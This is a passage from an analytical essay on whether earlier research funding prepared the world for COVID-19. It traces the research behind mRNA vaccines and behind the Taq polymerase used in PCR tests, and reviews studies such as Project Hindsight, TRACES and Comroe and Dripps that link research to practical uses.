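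Weissman told the Association of American Medical Colleges that the lipids his group adopted had come from work on small interfering RNA, a different molecule used to block genes. The lipids increased protein production about a thousandfold. They also stimulated antibody production, which Weissman called "pure luck", since their designers had wanted to deliver a drug and had no reason to look for an ingredient that strengthens vaccines.

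Developing a good way to deliver the mRNA took a long time after 2005. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a 2015 paper from Weissman's laboratory on how mice make protein from modified mRNA in lipid nanoparticles. According to IFP, Moderna also improved the lipids considerably after it turned to vaccines in 2013. A government that ordered a vaccine as soon as the 2005 paper came out would have had a tolerable mRNA molecule but no good way to deliver it.

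### The shape of the spike

A coronavirus infects a cell by fusing its own membrane with the cell's. The spike protein drives this fusion by folding from one shape into another. Before infection, the spike is in its *prefusion* shape, so antibodies that bind to this shape can stop the virus entering the cell. Antibodies that bind only to the *postfusion* shape mostly act too late to prevent infection. The prefusion shape is unstable, which makes vaccine design harder because an isolated spike can refold before the immune system has responded to that shape.

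Researchers learned how much the shape matters from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which kills many young children. Lalani and colleagues describe how Barney Graham led decades of work on why an RSV vaccine had failed in 1966. He did this work first at Vanderbilt University and from 2000 at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In 2013 researchers identified the prefusion form of RSV's fusion protein, which proved a much better target than the postfusion form. Graham worked with Jason McLellan, later of the University of Texas, and Andrew Ward of the Scripps institute, and in 2016 researchers obtained the prefusion structure of a human coronavirus from the same branch of the family as the one that causes COVID-19.

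They could then try to lock the shape in place. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), caused by another coronavirus, was already killing more than 30 per cent of the people known to have it. The review *Antibodies and vaccines against Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus* describes how Pallesen and colleagues replaced two amino acids in the MERS spike with proline, an unusually stiff one. They put the prolines where two coiled segments join, a part of the protein that has to rearrange during fusion. The prolines made that harder, so the spike stayed in its prefusion shape. This version, called S-2P, produced antibodies that neutralised the virus more strongly, and across a broader range of strains, than those produced by the natural spike.

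The MERS result is stronger evidence for the value of one component than any later comparison between COVID-19 vaccines, because the researchers compared the same protein with and without the change. However, they measured only antibodies, and nobody has yet used the result to protect people against MERS. In February 2026 *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine* reported a promising candidate in animals and noted that no safe and effective MERS vaccine existed. The first large benefit from stabilising the MERS spike came through COVID-19 vaccines.

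### From the sequence to the first dose

On 31 December 2019 the Chinese government told the World Health Organization about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and on 10 January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the virus's genetic sequence, according to *Scabs and Failure*, Robert Bazell's history of the vaccines for the Simons Foundation. Kizzmekia Corbett, who worked on the spike at the NIH, told Bazell that thanks to the MERS research her group had the correct form of the new spike ready for experiments within a few days. The group worked with Moderna, which could make mRNA for the spike at once because synthesising mRNA from a chosen gene takes only a few hours, according to IFP. Researchers confirmed the structure of the new spike within weeks.

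NIH's *Persistence Pays Off* (2023) reports that the first trial of an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 was enrolling volunteers by March. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines in December. On 8 December, 333 days after the sequence appeared, a 90-year-old woman in Coventry received the first dose of an approved vaccine. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken four years.

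Earlier research on RNA and spike proteins mostly shortened the vaccine's design, which took days, and the preparation for the first trial, which took at most 81 days. The other 250 or so days went on trials and manufacturing, where speed depended on running stages in parallel and building capacity before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Even if scientists had known everything about the spike in January, people would have waited most of the year for a vaccine. Bazell suggests that research could shorten the remaining time by identifying which changes in the blood reliably show that a vaccine has worked, so that trials would not have to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill.

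The older research did contribute to the trials. Shane Crotty of the La Jolla Institute for Immunology told Bazell that HIV research had created the laboratories, measuring methods and trial networks that scientists switched to COVID-19 within days. Crotty is crediting his own field, but the claim is plausible. He is describing equipment and organised teams as much as knowledge. The money for them came from the search for an HIV vaccine, in which roughly 200 candidates had failed.

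### What the researchers were aiming at

Nearly all of these people had a medical aim, though none was trying to stop a coronavirus pandemic in 2020. Karikó wanted to treat patients with proteins that their own bodies made, and Weissman wanted an HIV vaccine. Graham's group was designing vaccines from the start, and its work on MERS concerned a close relative of the virus that caused the pandemic. In the terms of Stokes's grid, most of this is use-inspired research. Even Bazell's article, which belongs to a series commissioned to show how basic science prepared the way for the response to COVID-19, mostly describes the search for vaccines against HIV and MERS.

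The grant records are more informative than the recollections. The 2005 paper acknowledges three NIH grants, and Grantome has the text of one. That grant began in 2002, with an end date in 2007, and paid the University of Pennsylvania $396,250 in the 2003 financial year. An AIDS research panel reviewed it. The applicants proposed an HIV vaccine in which dendritic cells would carry mRNA. They also promised to find out how those cells process such mRNA, and hoped the work might open "a new avenue for vaccine development in general".

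The proposal also described RNA's ability to stimulate dendritic cells as an advantage. Three years later the paper explained how to suppress that ability. The funder might have lost the discovery by holding the researchers strictly to their plan, but it might never have paid for the work without an interest in HIV. The grant set a medical goal and left a good deal of room for a surprising answer, so it doesn't clearly support the case for either open or directed funding.

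Undirected research probably contributed more through the earlier discoveries that Karikó and Weissman relied on. The crucial clue was that transfer RNA has many modified nucleosides, and they could use it because other biochemists had already catalogued nearly a hundred kinds. In 2005 nobody knew what most of the modifications were for. The paper calls their role "very puzzling", since even transfer RNA could work without them. The biochemists who catalogued them therefore probably had no practical use in mind. The discovery of mRNA itself, which the first section traced to the Cambridge meeting of 1960, was similarly undirected.

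The lag seems to have been shorter for work closer to its eventual use. The first approved mRNA vaccine came about sixty years after the discovery of mRNA. For modified mRNA the lag was fifteen years, and for the prefusion structure of RSV it was seven, if the COVID-19 vaccines count as the first practical use of both. All three lags come from a single success and ended with the same pandemic, so they are weak evidence of how long similar research would take without an emergency. But they suggest that a funder expecting an emergency within ten years would have done better with a project like Graham's than with a catalogue of nucleosides, even though the vaccine needed both.

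### Who paid, and who refused

Lalani and colleagues counted the American public money that went directly into the vaccines' main inventions between 1985 and 2019. Of the $337 million, 44 per cent came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays for defences against health emergencies, 21 per cent from the Department of Defense, and 35 per cent from the NIH, mostly through its institute for infectious diseases. About two-thirds therefore came from agencies with a specific danger in mind, which spent it mainly on developing vaccines. This is partly because the study counted only direct funding, which would have excluded a grant to catalogue nucleosides.

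The best-known part of the story is Karikó's failure to win grants. Through the early 1990s she applied repeatedly for funding to work on mRNA and was refused every time. The university took her off the path to a permanent post and demoted her in 1995. The Good Science Project's *Reupping an Article on Katalin Kariko*, a newsletter on science funding, ties the demotion directly to the refusals. IFP reports that the NIH and others turned down further proposals after she began working with Weissman. Leading journals also rejected the 2005 paper, and the Good Science Project reports that *Nature* considered it an incremental contribution.

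The NIH helped pay for the 2005 paper through grants that fit Weissman's interest in HIV, although popular versions of the story often give the impression that it refused to fund the discovery. The NIH also lists its institutes for heart disease and for neurological disorders among Karikó's supporters. The refusals show that reviewers rated her own proposals too low to fund when she was working without Weissman. Weissman doesn't blame the reviewers. He told the AAMC that there are thousands of crazy ideas, that nobody can tell which will work, and that there isn't enough money to fund them all.

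The Good Science Project goes further and wants funders to deliberately back people and ideas that look unpromising. It argues that 10,000 grants to people like the young Karikó would be worth it if only one had an effect comparable to hers. At a few million dollars each, the grants would cost tens of billions, which could still be worthwhile given the $11 trillion loss that Roope and colleagues used. But the figure of one in 10,000 is an illustration, and one success story is not enough to estimate the real rate. Karikó's case is good evidence that peer review can miss something important, but finding out how often it does would require following the other rejected applicants too.

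Besides funding, the discovery faced two obstacles after 2005. Few people thought it was worth using, and those who did had to negotiate for the rights. Weissman expected the telephone to ring constantly after publication, but it was quiet for three or four years. According to IFP, the two scientists could not raise enough money to pay the licence fees the university wanted, and the university eventually licensed their patents to Cellscript, a small laboratory supply company, for $300,000.

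### Whether the money or the knowledge came too late

IFP argues that mRNA vaccines could have been available years before the pandemic. Emergency programmes solved the remaining design and manufacturing problems within months, so it concludes that the main limitation had been resources rather than a fundamental gap in knowledge. The argument is partly persuasive. Much of the pharmaceutical industry regarded mRNA as hopeless because of earlier failures with DNA and viral vaccines against HIV, and vaccines promised little profit. BioNTech was short of cash in 2019, and its public share offering that October raised little more than half of what it had hoped for.

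But the speed of 2020 is weak evidence about what money could have achieved in 2006, because scientists knew more by 2020. They had better lipids, the structure of the RSV protein and a proven way to stabilise a coronavirus spike. Some of that might have come sooner with more money, but IFP doesn't show how much sooner. Vaccine trials also finish faster during a pandemic, when many people are catching the disease, and money can't easily reproduce those conditions. IFP concedes that the scepticism about mRNA was arguably reasonable at the time.

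Sources also disagree about how far mRNA vaccines had come by the start of the pandemic. Rey writes that they had already proved safe and effective in tens of thousands of people, while IFP calls them a largely untested concept with some early successes in humans. IFP's description fits better with 2020, when some experts advising economists on a vaccine plan for the White House still thought it fanciful that mRNA could play a role.

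Other scientists might have found the effect of modified nucleosides if Karikó and Weissman hadn't. Their 2005 paper built on a discovery from 2000, that one Toll-like receptor recognises bacterial DNA because that DNA lacks a chemical modification common in mammals, and tested whether RNA works the same way. In 2004 two other groups had published evidence that TLR7 and TLR8 respond to single-stranded RNA. With several laboratories so close to the question, one of them would probably have tried modified RNA before long. But the lack of calls after the paper came out suggests that very few people wanted to use mRNA as a drug, and somebody interested only in immunology might have published the result without following it up. Nobody can estimate the delay precisely, but a few years seems more plausible than forever. The vaccine was needed in 2020, fifteen years after the paper, so a delay of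 a few years could have mattered a great deal.

### Vaccines that lacked one component

Some manufacturers made COVID-19 vaccines without one of the two changes, which offers a rough test of whether the changes were necessary. CureVac, a German company, had more experience with mRNA than almost anyone. In 2013, after receiving money from the US Department of Defense, it had begun the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, against rabies. Its first COVID-19 candidate used unmodified mRNA and protected people much less well than the vaccines from Moderna and from Pfizer and BioNTech.

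That is what one would expect if the modification mattered, but CureVac's vaccine also used a different dose, which may have been too small. Leaving out the modification may itself have limited the dose, because unmodified mRNA causes more inflammation, which can reduce how much people tolerate. The trials also took place at different times and in different populations, and the circulating variants had changed. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give comparable volunteers the same mRNA in the same lipids, with and without the modification, at several doses.

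The 2008 mouse experiments changed only the nucleoside, but they measured luciferase in the spleen. The vaccine trials measured disease in people, but the vaccines differed in several other ways besides the nucleoside. Together, these results make it likely that modified nucleosides helped substantially. They don't establish that a good mRNA vaccine was impossible without modified nucleosides, particularly since a company forced to use unmodified mRNA might have found another way to reduce the inflammation.

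The vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca used neither mRNA nor the stabilised spike. Instead, a harmless virus carried the gene for the natural, unstabilised protein into cells. The vaccine worked, so neither modified mRNA nor a stabilised spike was necessary for a useful vaccine in the first year. IFP reports that it was less effective than the mRNA vaccines and that the trials raised the possibility of harmful side effects. We can't tell whether a stabilised spike in the same carrier virus would have narrowed the gap in effectiveness, because almost everything else about the vaccine was different too.

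The value of the two discoveries depends heavily on what other vaccines would have achieved without them. At the beginning of 2020 many people considered the Oxford method the better bet, since its developers had already tried it in experimental vaccines against MERS, influenza and Zika. Without the mRNA vaccines, governments would probably have relied on it and on other vaccines that were close behind. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year. Only the deaths that the other vaccines would not have prevented can be credited to mRNA, and that number is unknown.

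That part could still be very large. About 92 per cent of fully vaccinated Americans had received an mRNA vaccine, and other manufacturers would have had to replace those doses while already struggling to supply everyone else. The Oxford vaccine's carrier method also came from older research, so that vaccine is not an argument against preparing early. Scientists had developed such carriers largely while looking for an HIV vaccine, and a well-known trial of one had failed so badly in 2007 that Merck closed its whole HIV vaccine programme.

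## Case history: the heat-stable enzyme behind PCR tests

Laboratories were diagnosing COVID-19 with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) months before anyone received a vaccine. PCR copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to detect, and the most common enzyme used to do this is Taq polymerase. It comes from a bacterium that the microbiologist Thomas Brock and his student Hudson Freeze found in a Yellowstone hot spring in 1966, when Brock simply wanted to know what could live there. Brock's work is a much better example of undirected research than the work on mRNA and spike proteins, most of which had a medical aim.

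### How PCR makes a billion copies

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, and the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other. A technician puts the DNA in a tube with loose nucleotides, a polymerase (an enzyme that builds new DNA along an existing strand) and two primers, short synthetic pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the chosen stretch. *PCR in Forensic Science* divides each cycle into three steps:

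1. Heat, typically about 95°C, separates the two strands.
2. The tube cools, and a primer binds to the matching sequence on each strand.
3. The tube warms slightly, and the polymerase extends each primer, nucleotide by nucleotide, into a copy.

Each cycle can double the number of copies, so thirty cycles could turn one molecule into 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. Real reactions produce fewer. *Thermophilic Nucleic Acid Polymerases and Their Application in Xenobiology* puts Taq's efficiency at around 80 per cent. If each cycle copies 80 per cent of the molecules, thirty cycles produce 1.8^30, or about 45 million.

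Primers are usually 15 to 25 nucleotides long. There are about a trillion possible sequences of 20 nucleotides, so a primer of that length seldom matches anything else in the sample by chance. Anyone who knows a new virus's genetic sequence can order primers for it and leave the rest of the method largely unchanged.

The first version of PCR used a polymerase from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. *Single-Cell Isolation and Gene Analysis* describes the protocol as 20 to 27 cycles, each with two minutes at 95°C and two minutes at 37°C. The heat that separated the DNA strands also destroyed the enzyme, so somebody had to open every tube and add more in every cycle. Norman Arnheim, who helped to develop PCR, called this "excruciatingly painful" in Nautilus' *From a Pink Squiggle to the Human Genome Project* (2016). A thousand samples run for 27 cycles would have needed about 27,000 additions.

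Taq loses half its activity after 45 to 50 minutes at 95°C. The original protocol kept the tube that hot for at most 54 minutes in total, so nearly half of a single dose would still be working at the end. A technician could therefore add the enzyme once, close the tube and leave a machine to change the temperature. Taq also allowed the primers to bind at a higher temperature. At 37°C, a primer can stick to a sequence that only partly matches. Most of these mismatched pairs separate in a hotter tube, so the reaction copies less of the wrong DNA.

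The coronavirus carries its genes in RNA, which PCR can't copy directly. A COVID-19 test therefore starts with reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that makes DNA from an RNA template. Biologists discovered it in 1970 in viruses that cause tumours in animals. Research on these viruses had more obvious medical relevance than research on hot springs. Once the sequence of the new coronavirus appeared on 10 January 2020, laboratories could design primers without a sample of the virus. Researchers published a test protocol before the end of the month.

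### From a hot spring to a commercial kit

Brock stopped at Yellowstone during a long drive in 1964 and wondered how anything could live in water at about 70°C. The National Science Foundation, the American agency that mainly funds basic research, then supported him with a three-year grant, according to its account, NSF's *PCR*. On the website of the Pleasant Valley Conservancy (2017), a nature reserve he and his wife established, Brock also credited the US Atomic Energy Commission and the two universities that employed him. He told Devitt (2013), in *Decades on, bacterium’s discovery feted as paragon of basic science*, that he had wanted a simple system for studying microbial ecology and that all his work had been basic research.

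Freeze grew the bacterium that autumn, and they named it *Thermus aquaticus*. He told Nautilus that he hadn't expected it to amount to anything, although he remembered visitors from Procter & Gamble who wondered whether it had a use, perhaps in laundry detergent. The two researchers deposited samples in the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to other scientists at little or no cost. In 1976 Chien, Edgar and Trela reported in *Deoxyribonucleic acid polymerase from the extreme thermophile Thermus aquaticus* that they had purified the bacterium's polymerase, which worked best at 80°C. According to *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology*, this was Chien's master's project.

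Two people had the idea of PCR independently. Around 1971 Kjell Kleppe, who worked in the laboratory of the Nobel laureate Har Gobind Khorana, described copying a short piece of DNA between two primers, but hardly anyone took it up. Primers were then laborious to make, and biologists knew few DNA sequences worth copying. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, had the idea while driving one night in April 1983. *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property* (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006) quotes his recollection that machines had taken over much of his laboratory's work of making short pieces of DNA, which left him time "to think and to putter".

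The commercial work also began with some freedom, but Cetus soon directed it fairly tightly. The company wanted diagnostic tests and cancer drugs, and its managers worried that a general research tool would use up resources. Mullis saw his first convincing result in December 1983, but colleagues largely ignored the poster he presented the following June. Cetus then put more scientists on the project, mainly to develop PCR for diagnostics, and they had reliable results by November 1984.

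To avoid adding enzyme in every cycle, the team tested several heat-loving species and chose *T. aquaticus*, which it obtained from the public collection. Cetus's patent on Taq, *Purified thermostable enzyme* (Gelfand, Stoffel and colleagues, 1989), mentions that another company had already sold a polymerase from the bacterium, but that product lost much of its activity in storage. Cetus's scientists purified the enzyme in three weeks of overtime, according to Fore and colleagues, and found that adding a detergent kept it stable.

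Cetus and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer began selling PCR kits and machines in November 1987, about 18 years after the bacterium's description was published and 11 years after its enzyme was purified. The main scientific paper on PCR with Taq followed in 1988. In 1991 the drug company Roche paid $300 million for the rights to PCR, which earned its various owners about $2 billion in royalties, but Yellowstone received nothing. This fits well with Nelson's explanation of why firms neglect basic research, since a company that had paid for Brock's trips in the 1960s would have had no obvious way to collect any of that money either.

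### PCR without Brock

Mullis had PCR working with the *E. coli* enzyme before he used Taq, although *The Yellowstone Microbe That Changed the World*, an article in an online encyclopedia of Wyoming history, claims that he could never have invented PCR without Taq. Before Cetus adopted Taq, its engineers had also built a crude machine to change the temperature, which they called "Mr. Cycle", as the Cetus scientist Henry Erlich recalls in *A Not So Simple Idea* (2023). Taq made a tedious procedure routine. Without a heat-stable enzyme, a large laboratory might also have automated the repeated additions of enzyme, but the tests would have been slower and more expensive.

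Someone other than Brock could have found the bacterium. Brock and Freeze (1969), in *Thermus aquaticus gen. n. and sp. n., a Nonsporulating Extreme Thermophile*, reported strains from a Californian spring and from hot tap water far from any spring. A microbiologist needed only an incubator set to 70–75°C and an unusually dilute growth medium. Researchers had studied heat-loving bacteria from water since at least 1922 but missed this one because they grew their cultures at lower temperatures. The bacterium was easy to find for anyone who thought of looking, which is a reason to expect that its discovery would have been delayed without Brock, but not for very long.

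The second of the four claims, that the knowledge would not have existed in time without the funding, is considerably weaker here than for modified mRNA. Cetus didn't need the bacterium until 1985, nineteen years after Freeze grew it, and then purified the enzyme in weeks. If another microbiologist had found *T. aquaticus* in 1976, PCR would probably have reached the market at about the same time. COVID-19 tests weren't needed until much later still.

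Other heat-stable enzymes would probably have worked as well. Gelfand and colleagues name seven other species with heat-resistant polymerases. A company has reason to make such a list long, so that its patent covers as many substitutes as possible. Being on the list doesn't show that an enzyme works well in PCR. However, manufacturers sold an enzyme from one of these species, *Thermus thermophilus*, in the early years of PCR. Scientists had mentioned the enzyme in a conference abstract in 1974, two years before Chien's paper. *Extreme thermal environments* lists more enzymes that came into use after Taq, including Pfu, Vent and Pwo.

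These substitutes depend on Brock's work more than they appear to. Five of the seven species belong to *Thermus*, the genus he and Freeze established, and Devitt credits Brock and Freeze's discovery with setting the stage for the study of life in extreme environments. Without that discovery, biologists might have found the other species later too. At least one species on the list, *Bacillus stearothermophilus*, was known before 1966, but its polymerase works best at a somewhat lower temperature. Brock's largest contribution may therefore have been to show people where to look, which is harder to value or replace than a single enzyme.

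Some methods avoid repeated heating. *Enzyme-Assisted Nucleic Acid Amplification in Molecular Diagnosis* compares PCR with five methods that copy DNA or RNA at a constant temperature, and judges them at least as efficient as PCR. If PCR had been impractical, laboratories in 2020 could have relied on these. But their inventors developed them after PCR and could use it in their research, so some of the five might not have existed without it. Given all the substitutes, a world without Taq would very likely still have had a genetic test for the coronavirus, though perhaps a more expensive one with less equipment already in place.

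### An emergency tool that other customers had paid for

By 2020 PCR had been on the market for more than thirty years. In 1989 it was already used to diagnose Lyme disease, identify suspects, settle paternity and match organ donors to patients. Hospitals and laboratories had bought the machines and trained their staff for routine work. In options terms, companies had paid most of the cost of exercising the option back in the 1980s because they expected a profit, and the emergency use was a by-product.

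That makes Brock's grant better evidence for the general economic return on basic research than for preparedness, since a government that never thought about pandemics would have had the same reasons to fund him. The market still helped with preparedness, because when knowledge has everyday uses, customers pay to keep people in practice and the government doesn't have to. Coronavirus vaccines had no such customers before 2020, so public agencies had to keep that work going.

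AIDS is a better test than COVID-19 of PCR's usefulness in an emergency, because the AIDS epidemic was already spreading when Cetus developed the method. The Cetus scientist John Sninsky quickly adapted PCR to measure how much HIV was in a patient's blood. A ten-year delay would hardly have mattered for COVID-19, but it would have deprived doctors of that measurement for much of the AIDS epidemic's first two decades. Brock's work may therefore have had its greatest option value in the AIDS epidemic, which advocates of basic research now mention less often. But only a delay to PCR itself would have had that effect, and PCR didn't strictly need Taq.

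The bacterium was also unusually cheap to keep. Weisbrod's reasoning favoured standing teams over papers because teams can't be stored, but that reason doesn't apply to a microbe. Cetus needed a culture that somebody had kept alive and a published account of how to grow it, not Brock, who had moved on to other work, or anyone he had trained. Collections of organisms, tissue samples or data can preserve some of the value of undirected research after the researchers have gone, for far less than a laboratory costs.

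Brock's story is now a standard argument for funding basic research, though people chose it because it turned out well. He and Freeze won a 2013 Golden Goose Award, a prize for odd-sounding federally funded research that later proved valuable. *Hud Freeze and the discovery that changed the world* (LaFee, 2025) reports that *Nature* had just named their discovery one of seven that changed the world.

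Even with PCR available, the United States was slow to start testing for COVID-19. In February 2020 the national public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sent test kits to laboratories around the country, and many of those laboratories got positive signals from control samples that contained no virus. The problem wasn't PCR itself, which laboratories in other countries were already using to test patients. Plenty of American hospitals and universities had the machines and expertise to make their own tests, but emergency rules kept most of them from using those tests on patients until the end of the month. One bad component therefore held up testing in the country that had invented PCR and had been selling it since 1987. More basic research would not have shortened the delay, but a second supplier or advance permission for other laboratories probably would have.

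## Studies that trace products back to research and research forward to use

People know about Brock and Karikó because their research turned out to matter. Suppose that ten important treatments all depended on undirected research. Funders might have paid for 20 such projects, of which half succeeded, or for 100,000, of which ten succeeded. Studying the ten treatments, however closely, can't show whether the success rate was one in two or one in 10,000.

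Researchers have tried two ways of doing better. *Backward tracing* starts from a successful product and looks for the research it depended on. It still selects successes, but it can show what kinds of research they needed and how old that research was. Judging which kind was better value also requires knowing what each cost. If undirected research produced 60 per cent of the key papers and received 60 per cent of the money, it produced no more key papers for the money than other research did. *Forward tracing* starts from a set of research results or grants and counts how many led to a use. This gives a success rate, but it misses any use that appears after the counting stops.

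### Project Hindsight

In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know what its research had contributed to its weapons. For Project Hindsight, teams of specialists compared 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope, with the older equipment that had done roughly the same job. They looked for science and technology that the older version lacked and traced it back to "Events", their term for somebody having a new idea and then testing it. Each team had about three months, and together they described 710 Events.

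Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They classified 91 per cent of the Events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly 95 per cent were motivated by a recognised defence need. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two Events in 700, came from undirected science.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, compares the sources of useful knowledge with spending, which most studies that trace products back to research do not do. Over roughly the period in question, the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. If every dollar had been equally likely to help a weapons designer, nearly 40 per cent of the useful knowledge would have come from the other funders, but only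 about 5 per cent did. Some of this gap is to be expected, because research on missile guidance is more likely to be useful in a missile than research on television sets is. The comparison is also between funders, so it does not answer the question here, which is how directed research compares with undirected research.

The low figure for undirected science depends heavily on how the teams counted. They ignored everything before 1945 and looked only for differences between the new weapon and the old one. If the designers of both weapons used Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, the count left out that contribution from undirected science. Sherwin and Isenson said their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. They thought it reached engineers mainly through established theories, handbooks and university courses. About nine in ten of the contributors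 the teams identified had degrees in science or engineering.

Counting Events also weights them equally, so the invention of the transistor counts the same as a small improvement to a torpedo.

### The reply from the National Science Foundation

Project Hindsight was awkward for the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, so the foundation commissioned its own study from a research institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows five inventions back to their origins: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics that early computers used for memory) and matrix isolation, a laboratory technique. It concludes that all five started from research with no practical mission.

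The history of ferrites begins with work on crystal chemistry in 1895. Research on ferrites peaked in the 1930s, and they were first used commercially in the computers of the early 1950s.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| **Who paid for it** | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| **What it traced** | Improvements to 20 existing kinds of military equipment | Five new civilian inventions |
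| **How far back it looked** | To 1945, about 20 years | As far as the 1850s |
| **What counted as undirected** | Mostly small university projects outside any larger programme run by an agency with a practical mission | Research motivated by the search for knowledge, without special regard for its use |
| **Undirected share of events** | 0.3 per cent | About 70 per cent |

People often explain the disagreement between TRACES and Hindsight by how far back each study looked, and we can roughly test this with the TRACES data. In TRACES, 70 per cent of the undirected events happened at least 20 years before the invention, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. Leaving out all events that old would have lowered the undirected share from about 70 per cent to between 40 and 55 per cent, depending on how many of the remaining events were late development work. That is a large drop,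 but the share would still be more than a hundred times Hindsight's.

The choice of products must explain some of the remaining gap, since a new kind of device is closer to the science behind it than the second version of a missile is. But the definitions probably matter at least as much. A physicist might study electrons in solids out of curiosity, in a laboratory that belongs to a navy programme. This work is directed under Hindsight's definition because it is part of a larger programme with a practical mission, but TRACES could count it as undirected because the physicist has no particular use in mind.

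Much important research was not clearly directed or undirected. Hindsight's teams found four groups of scientific Events on which many different weapons relied: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and fuels, and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems engineers faced. Stokes would have called much of it use-inspired. Such work is directed under Hindsight's definition and undirected under a loose reading of the one in TRACES, so each study credits it to its own sponsor's kind of research.

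### Whether practical missions did the work

Hindsight seems to support Senator Kilgore's view, against Bush, that practical missions produced the important technologies much more than free inquiry did. Of Hindsight's Events, 61 per cent were aimed at a specific requirement of a weapon system, and more than 85 per cent of the technological ones came after a group working on the application had defined the problem.

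The officials responsible for Hindsight didn't accept that conclusion themselves. They wrote that people who only wanted a smaller and tougher amplifier, and knew nothing of wave mechanics or of electrons in solids, would hardly have invented the transistor. A search for new power sources wouldn't have led anyone to the atomic nucleus either without the earlier work of Curie and Fermi. A mission can direct researchers to a problem, but it can't supply an idea from a field that doesn't exist yet. Both sides may therefore be right about different stages. Missions seem to have been very good at turning fairly recent knowledge into equipment, but the knowledge that made them feasible was often decades older and came from people with other interests.

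Two of Hindsight's less famous findings are more directly relevant to preparedness. In at least three cases, the department began developing a weapon after being wrongly assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. For one of the three, the Lance missile, about 41 per cent of the Events came after development had started. The engineers had extrapolated from what they knew and had been too optimistic. Anyone who judges before an emergency that existing knowledge is sufficient may well make the same mistake, and will then need research during the emergency as well as before it.

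The teams also found that a significant number of the important scientific contributions came from outside the circle of recognised experts. In the cases they examined, the successful researcher had disagreed with colleagues about the best approach, left the group and found money elsewhere. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs several competing funders. This fits Karikó's experience with reviewers, and it bears more on how many funders there are than on whether they set the topic.

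### Comroe and Dripps, and the attempt to repeat them

In medicine, the best-known study tracing advances back to research is one that Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published in *Science* in 1976. They took the top ten medical advances and worked out the sequence of discoveries that had led to them, according to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010). Speaking of Research is an advocacy group and was defending the study against a critic. A document in NIH's historical collection describes how Comroe traced open-heart surgery back over many decades to research that seemed unrelated to surgery at the time, including studies of oxygen transfer and membrane permeability.

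Comroe and Dripps reported that 41 per cent of the essential articles described work that had no clinical aim at the time, and that 62 per cent of the key articles came from basic research. Advocates usually quote the larger number. But if both percentages describe the same set of articles, at least 21 per cent of the articles were basic research with a clinical aim. The share with no clinical aim is 41 per cent, which is smaller but still substantial.

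Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called the study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, responded by trying to apply the original method to the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the method, as Comroe and Dripps had reported it, was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

Grant and colleagues then devised another method. They surveyed experts to choose five of the most important advances in newborn care, and searched publication databases for the research behind them. Only 2 to 21 per cent of that research was basic, and it was about 17 years old by the time of the advance. They rightly warn against reading too much into these figures. Because they studied a different field and found their papers in a different way, their result doesn't show that 2 to 21 per cent was the correct answer for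 Comroe and Dripps' ten advances, though it does show that nobody should base a budget on 62 per cent. British research councils had meanwhile raised the share of their civil research budget that went to basic research from 42 to 61 per cent in seven years, and people often cited Comroe and Dripps in support of such increases.

### What became of 101 promising findings

To measure a success rate, researchers have to choose the research before knowing how it turned out. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, looked at what had come of 101 articles published in six major basic science journals from 1979 to 1983. Each was chosen because its authors had clearly claimed that their work promised a new way to treat or prevent disease.

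About two decades later, 27 of the 101 technologies had reached a randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five had led to treatments licensed for clinical use, and only one was in extensive use. A 2008 article in *Science* repeated the last two figures, and Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research* discusses that article. With only one of the 101 in extensive use, the true rate could plausibly range from well under 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

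This rate is probably too high to expect from undirected research, at least for direct uses, because the 101 articles came from researchers who already had a medical use in mind, unlike Brock in Yellowstone. But the study counted only treatments and preventive measures that came from the finding itself. It would have missed Taq polymerase, which was used in testing and in other people's research. It would also have missed a result that helped by steering a competitor away from an approach that wouldn't work.

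A success rate of one in 100 can justify funding if the successes are valuable enough. The grant in the worked example was usually worth making even at odds of one in 10,000. However, the rate for the 101 articles covers any widespread medical use over about twenty years. The chance that a finding arrives in time to help in a particular emergency must be smaller.

### Following grants into patents and drugs

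Databases now let economists follow tens of thousands of grants at once. They usually trace each grant to the papers that acknowledge it, then to the patents that cite those papers, and then to the drugs those patents protect. Sampat's *Taking Stock* reviews this research for the NIH and describes his 2017 study with Danielle Li and Pierre Azoulay. In that study, only 8 per cent of NIH grants led directly to a patent, but 31 per cent produced papers that a company's patent later cited. Studies that work backward from products can't provide such rates. However, most patents never become products, and a company may cite a paper it hardly used.

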